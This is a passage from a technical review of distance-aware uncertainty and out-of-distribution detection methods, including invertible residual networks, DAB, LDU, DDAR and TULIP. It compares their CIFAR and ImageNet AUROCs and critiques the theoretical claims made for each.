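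The constraint lowers accuracy somewhat. Behrmann and colleagues limited the spectral norm of each of the three convolutions in a branch to $\gamma$. Without a limit, the classification error was 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and 24.0% on CIFAR-100. With $\gamma=0.9$ it rose only to 6.8% and 24.6%, but with $\gamma=0.5$ it rose to 8.7% and 29.5%. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes one reason for such losses. In a network whose layers can never stretch a distance, gradients shrink as they pass through, which limits what the network can learn. In a residual network this affects only the branches, because the shortcut passes $x$ on unchanged.

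The guaranteed bounds on distance are very loose in these networks. With $\gamma=0.9$, a branch has a Lipschitz constant of at most $0.9^3=0.73$, so one block can have a distortion of up to 6.4. The CIFAR networks have 54 blocks, which allows a total distortion of about $3\times10^{43}$. Even with $\gamma=0.5$, the limit is about 780,000. The lower bound is positive, so the network enforces both properties, but at these settings the bound is of almost no use for predicting whether a distance score would detect an unfamiliar input.

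Invertibility also prevents the network from reducing the number of dimensions. Behrmann and colleagues replaced ordinary downsampling with an operation that moves pixels into additional channels, and padded the three colour channels with zeros to make 16. The network therefore represents a $32\times32$ image with 16,384 numbers at every layer, compared with DUE's 640 features. Averaging these numbers over the image before computing a score would remove the guarantee.

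One possible score is the exact input density, which requires the logarithm of the Jacobian's determinant. For a residual block, with $J_g$ the Jacobian of $g$, this is

$$\log\det(I+J_g)=\operatorname{tr}(J_g)-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(J_g^2)+\tfrac13\operatorname{tr}(J_g^3)-\dots,$$

and the series converges because $g$ is a contraction. Using five terms made training about four times as slow. The resulting density model was nearly as good as Glow on CIFAR-10, at 3.45 bits per dimension against 3.35, but it may also share Glow's habit of giving unfamiliar images high likelihood. The experiments covered classification, reconstruction and image generation, so they do not show whether having both properties improves uncertainty estimates.

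### The Distance Aware Bottleneck

*A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) takes almost the opposite approach and compresses the features. Its method, the Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB), maps each input $x$ to a Gaussian $p_x$ over a short feature vector. It also learns a codebook, a small set of Gaussians $q_1,\dots,q_k$ that together summarize the training data.

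DAB measures the distance $D(p_x,q_j)$ from an input to a code with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole distributions. Suppose a code has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input whose distribution has mean 3 and standard deviation 1 is 4.5 nats away. An input with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 is 1.8 nats away, although the distance between the means is zero.

The name comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits can describe data at a given level of error. Let $Z$ be a feature vector drawn from $p_x$, $Y$ the label and $Q$ the code assigned to the input. Training minimizes

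$$-I(Z;Y)+\beta\Big(I(X;Q)+\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[D(p_x,q_Q)\big]\Big).$$

The first term rewards features that predict the label. The second is the rate, which measures how much the assigned code reveals about the input, and the third is the average distance between inputs and their codes. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Update the network by gradient descent, keeping the codebook fixed.
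2. Assign each training example to the codes with probabilities $\pi_x(j)\propto\pi(j)\,e^{-\alpha D(p_x,q_j)}$, where $\pi(j)$ is the overall share of code $j$.
3. Move the codes closer to the examples assigned to them.
4. Recompute each share $\pi(j)$ as the average of the assignment probabilities.

The uncertainty of a new input is its expected distance to the codebook,

$$u(x)=\sum_j \pi_x(j)\,D(p_x,q_j).$$

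With two equally common codes at distances 1 and 4 and $\alpha=1$, the assignment probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is 1.14. DUQ also measures distance to centroids, but it needs one per class. DAB can use any number of codes, so it works for regression too.

Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with eight feature dimensions and ten codes, which added about 22,000 parameters to the network's 36.5 million. The table gives AUROCs averaged over ten runs. The last column is for ranking errors on CIFAR-10.

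| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Error ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.956 | 0.892 | – |
| Ensemble of five | 0.970 | 0.916 | 0.951 |
| DDU | 0.981 | 0.894 | 0.632 |
| SNGP | 0.971 | 0.908 | 0.897 |
| DAB | 0.986 | 0.922 | 0.930 |

DAB was best at detecting both unfamiliar datasets, though its lead over DDU on SVHN is about the size of the reported error. It also ranked errors better than the other single-pass methods. However, the comparison omits an ordinary network's softmax entropy. The figure for DDU, which comes from its softmax entropy, also looks too low, because Postels and colleagues obtained 0.782 from softmax entropy on corrupted images with a much less accurate network.

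### Can compressed features be informative?

Apostolopoulou and colleagues say that bottleneck methods encourage informative representations. DAB's features are informative about the label, but training penalizes any further information about the input. With $\alpha=1$, the value used in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the expression in large brackets is an upper bound on $I(X;Z)$. The rate is at most $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats for ten codes, so $I(X;Z)$ is at most 2.3 nats plus the average distance to the codes.

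In the toy problem where only $x_1$ predicts the label, encoding $x_2$ can raise this penalty but cannot improve the prediction. An optimal encoder can therefore ignore $x_2$ and map $(1,0)$ and $(1,1000)$ to the same distribution, which gives them the same uncertainty. DAB's score reflects distance in feature space, but DAB does not force the encoder to preserve distances between inputs or to keep information that the prediction doesn't need.

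The effects of the settings are consistent with these mixed results. With only two feature dimensions, the AUROC for SVHN fell from 0.986 to 0.748, so too little information is harmful. Going from eight dimensions to ten made no difference. Reducing $\beta$ to a tenth of its usual value, which weakens the compression, lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-100 images from 0.922 to 0.70. Letting the features keep more information evidently did not help, though a small $\beta$ also lets them drift away from the codes that the score relies on.

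### Prototypes in place of a Lipschitz constraint

Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) abandon the Lipschitz constraint in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* because it is impractical for large vision tasks. In their segmentation experiments on Cityscapes, the constraint reduced the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 76.8% to 58.4%, while their method, LDU, reached 76.6%.

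LDU compares the feature vector $z$ with $m$ trainable prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_m$ in what Franchi and colleagues call a distinction-maximization layer:

$$e_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{z\cdot p_i}{\|z\|\,\|p_i\|}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. A linear layer predicts the class from $e_1,\dots,e_m$. A small additional network predicts the classification loss from the same numbers, and its output is the uncertainty score. Two further loss terms push the prototypes apart and discourage features from relying on a single prototype.

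DDAR, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the same layer but passes its output to DUQ's class centroids, without DUQ's gradient penalty. Zhang and colleagues claim that DDAR overcomes feature collapse, and their proof rests on the inequality

$$\|e(z)-e(z')\|\le\tau\,\|z-z'\|.$$

They conclude that the representation preserves distances, but their result is only an upper bound, which a layer with constant output would also satisfy. The bound also applies only to the prototype layer, so if the network below it maps $(1,0)$ and $(1,1000)$ to the same features, the prototypes cannot separate them.

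Even the upper bound fails for features near zero. With a prototype at $(1,0)$, the features $(0.001,0)$ and $(-0.001,0)$ have similarities of 1 and $-1$, so $e$ jumps from 0.37 to 2.72 over a distance of 0.002.

The prototype layer can also cause collapse, even when the features preserve every distance. Suppose the features are the two inputs themselves. The familiar point $(0.001,1)$ and the very unfamiliar point $(1,1000)$ lie in the same direction from the origin, so they have the same similarity to every prototype and the same score. A network could avoid this by adding a constant feature, but the method does not require one.

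The terms meant to spread out the prototypes have problems too. LDU rewards Euclidean distance between prototypes, which can grow just because all of them become longer, without any change in their cosine similarities. DDAR's printed loss subtracts the cosine similarities between prototypes, so it is lowest when they all point the same way. This is probably a sign error, since the paper's stated aim is the opposite.

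Franchi and colleagues are more cautious and acknowledge they cannot guarantee separate features for familiar and unfamiliar data. In their test on the two interlocking crescents, LDU at first assigned high uncertainty only between the classes. It assigned high uncertainty away from the data only after they trained the loss predictor on artificial outliers. DDAR did not need outliers on the same problem. But Zhang and colleagues used a network with twelve residual layers, which may have preserved much of the input anyway. The example is therefore a poor test of their claim that DDAR works with any architecture.

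On real images the benefits are modest. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, LDU had an AUROC of 0.872 with 128 prototypes, compared with 0.851 for an ensemble and 0.845 for SNGP. It did worse with 32 prototypes (0.813) than with 16 (0.848), so more prototypes do not always help. For segmentation, LDU took 14 milliseconds per image, the same as an ordinary network, while an ensemble took 56. On simulated street scenes, it detected unfamiliar objects slightly better than the ensemble (0.882 compared with 0.871).

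In the DDAR experiments, the AUROC for SVHN was 0.949 for DDAR, 0.947 for an ensemble and 0.940 for SNGP. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset, DDAR and SNGP differed by less than the variation between runs. The description of the setup mistakenly gives the network as the small fully connected one from the crescents example, which could not plausibly reach the reported 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

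### Reading intermediate layers

In *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) let the final features collapse and compute uncertainty from earlier layers. They argue that preserving distances in the output helps only if those distances carry information about the label, and otherwise hinders the classifier.

They tested this on CIFAR-100 by removing training images in two ways. Spectral normalization improved accuracy when images were removed at random, but when they unbalanced the classes by removing images from only some of them, it reduced accuracy considerably in the more severe cases. The constraint can therefore help or harm the classifier depending on the data, although the experiment does not measure which distances were irrelevant.

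Their method, TULIP, attaches small classifiers to several intermediate layers and trains them together with the main network. Each has an output layer like SNGP's and produces its own uncertainty score $u_i(x)$. The final score is a weighted average,

$$u(x)=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,u_i(x)}{\sum_i r_i}.$$

To choose the weights $r_i$ without unfamiliar examples, Benkert and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images and ignore their labels. For each image, they count how often the predicted class changes from one small classifier to the next, so predictions of cat, dog, dog and cat contain two changes. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best separate images with many changes from those with few. The main network still makes the prediction, and the extra classifiers increase its size by about half.

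TULIP uses information from the earlier layers that later layers discard, rather than making the network keep more of it. Benkert and colleagues found that scores from the early layers alone were poor, because those layers also contain a lot of irrelevant detail. The density score on a ResNet's first layer had failed in much the same way.

The TULIP paper also offers a proof that some weighted sum of the distances at different layers equals the input distance, provided that the first layer never merges two inputs. The same weights cannot work for all pairs of inputs. Suppose the first layer cubes a single number and all later layers have constant output. The inputs 0 and 1 are then 1 apart after the first layer, and 0 and 2 are 8 apart. Recovering the original distances takes a weight of 1 for the first pair and $1/4$ for the second. In practice, TULIP leaves the first layer unconstrained,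 so it enforces neither property.

The table compares TULIP with SNGP on CIFAR-10 at three network depths. The last three columns give AUROCs for detecting SVHN.

| Network | Accuracy: SNGP | Accuracy: TULIP | Ordinary network | SNGP | TULIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.0% | 94.9% | 0.927 | 0.976 | 0.946 |
| ResNet-101 | 91.9% | 94.3% | 0.922 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| ResNet-152 | 90.5% | 94.2% | 0.928 | 0.847 | 0.945 |

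SNGP was clearly better on the smallest network, but it got worse with depth while TULIP remained stable. Benkert and colleagues attribute this to the bi-Lipschitz bounds, which loosen exponentially as layers are added. Looser bounds could explain worse detection, but not the drop in accuracy, so SNGP probably also trained less well on the deeper networks. On CIFAR-100, TULIP detected SVHN better than SNGP at all three depths, with an AUROC of 0.955 against 0.900 on ResNet-50.

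They also tested error ranking on CT scans of organs, training on scans from one viewing plane and adding scans from another plane at test time. TULIP had the highest AUROC in four of six combinations, but mostly by small margins. With axial scans for training and coronal scans added at test time, its AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.907 for SNGP and 0.906 for an ordinary network.

### Distance-aware layers on pretrained features

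Large pretrained networks rarely have Lipschitz constraints, and retraining them takes a lot of computation. A distance-aware layer can still use their features, but it cannot recover information lost during pretraining.

Apostolopoulou and colleagues added DAB to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and either fine-tuned the whole network or kept the ResNet fixed. On ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.743 with fine-tuning and 0.732 without, compared with 0.642 for an ensemble. Most of the improvement therefore came without changing the pretrained features. However, ImageNet-O favours methods like DAB, because its creators selected images that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified with high confidence.

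DAB on the fixed network also ranked errors about as well as the ensemble (0.866 against 0.861). For this test, Apostolopoulou and colleagues added a loss that pushed misclassified training images away from the codebook, so DAB's score was trained directly to detect errors, while the ensemble's was not. DAB's accuracy was 74.7%, close to the original pretrained network's 74.9% but below the ensemble's 78.4%.

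TULIP gained less when it used a fixed network. Benkert and colleagues attached its classifiers to a trained ResNet-101 and detected corrupted ImageNet images with an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.867 for the ordinary network and 0.877 for dropout. For text, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained BERT model on the CLINC chatbot requests. DDAR and SNGP both reached an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.917 for DUQ.

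Contrastively trained features should in theory suit a distance-aware layer because, under the assumptions of Zimmermann and colleagues, distances between features match distances between the hidden factors behind the images. However, the layer's length scale would need adjusting. Contrastive features usually have length 1, so no two are more than 2 apart, and with a length scale of 1, SNGP's kernel never falls below $e^{-2}\approx 0.14$. The layer would therefore treat an input as somewhat related to the training data even if its features pointed in the opposite direction. A length scale of 0.2 would reduce the kernel's minimum to practically zero.

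Distances between features learned without labels may also suit one kind of unfamiliar input but not another, as the distances between DINOv2 features did with inputs from other domains and inputs from new classes.

### Keeping only what distinguishes unfamiliar inputs

A proposal from 2025 questions the aim of keeping as much information as possible. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take a trained network's features $Z$ and derive new features $\tilde Z$ from them specifically for detection. Their loss has a term that rewards a large KL divergence between the distributions of $\tilde Z$ for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and an information bottleneck term of the form

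$$I(Z;\tilde Z)-\beta\,I(\tilde Z;U),$$

where $U$ indicates whether an input is unfamiliar. Minimizing this term discards everything in the original features that does not help to determine $U$. Since $U$ has only two values, it takes at most $\log 2=0.69$ nats to specify. This would avoid the problem of a density score that adds up hundreds of irrelevant features.

However, the method must assume how unfamiliar inputs are distributed, and the result depends on this assumption. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that if both familiar and unfamiliar features are Gaussian, the best transformation resembles ReAct, which clips large activations. If the unfamiliar features follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the best transformation resembles VRA, which reshapes activations by a different rule.

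Mondal and colleagues report that their theory also predicts a new transformation that outperforms existing ones for new classes and for many changes in image conditions. But a transformation that works well for one set of unfamiliar inputs may discard information needed to recognize another. Because $\tilde Z$ depends only on $Z$, it also cannot separate inputs that the original network maps to the same $Z$.

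### The designs side by side

The last two columns of the table give AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, for each design and for SNGP in the same experiments. LDU uses 128 prototypes, DDAR uses 256, and TULIP uses a ResNet-50.

| Design | Distances between inputs | Information about the input | AUROC | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible residual network | enforced, with very loose bounds | enforced | – | – |
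| DAB | not enforced | penalized beyond what predicts the label | 0.986 | 0.971 |
| LDU | not enforced | encouraged only as far as it predicts errors | 0.872 | 0.845 |
| DDAR | not enforced | encouraged indirectly, by spreading features over prototypes | 0.949 | 0.940 |
| TULIP | not enforced | read from earlier layers | 0.946 | 0.976 |
| Distance-aware layer on fixed features | depends on pretraining | depends on pretraining | – | – |
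| Features built for detection (2025) | not enforced | only what separates familiar from assumed unfamiliar inputs | – | – |

DAB, LDU and DDAR each have a slightly higher AUROC than SNGP within the same set of experiments, although none of them enforces either property. These gaps are much smaller than the variation in SNGP's own AUROC, which ranges from 0.845 to 0.976 across these experiments, so DAB's 0.986 and LDU's 0.872 are weak evidence that DAB is better.

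Another experiment with DAB helps separate the effect of its features from that of its score. Apostolopoulou and colleagues computed three scores from the same trained networks. The distance to the codebook detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.986, the entropy of the class probabilities with 0.964, and the largest class probability with 0.959. An ordinary network had reached 0.956, so most of DAB's improvement seems to come from using the codebook distance as the score.
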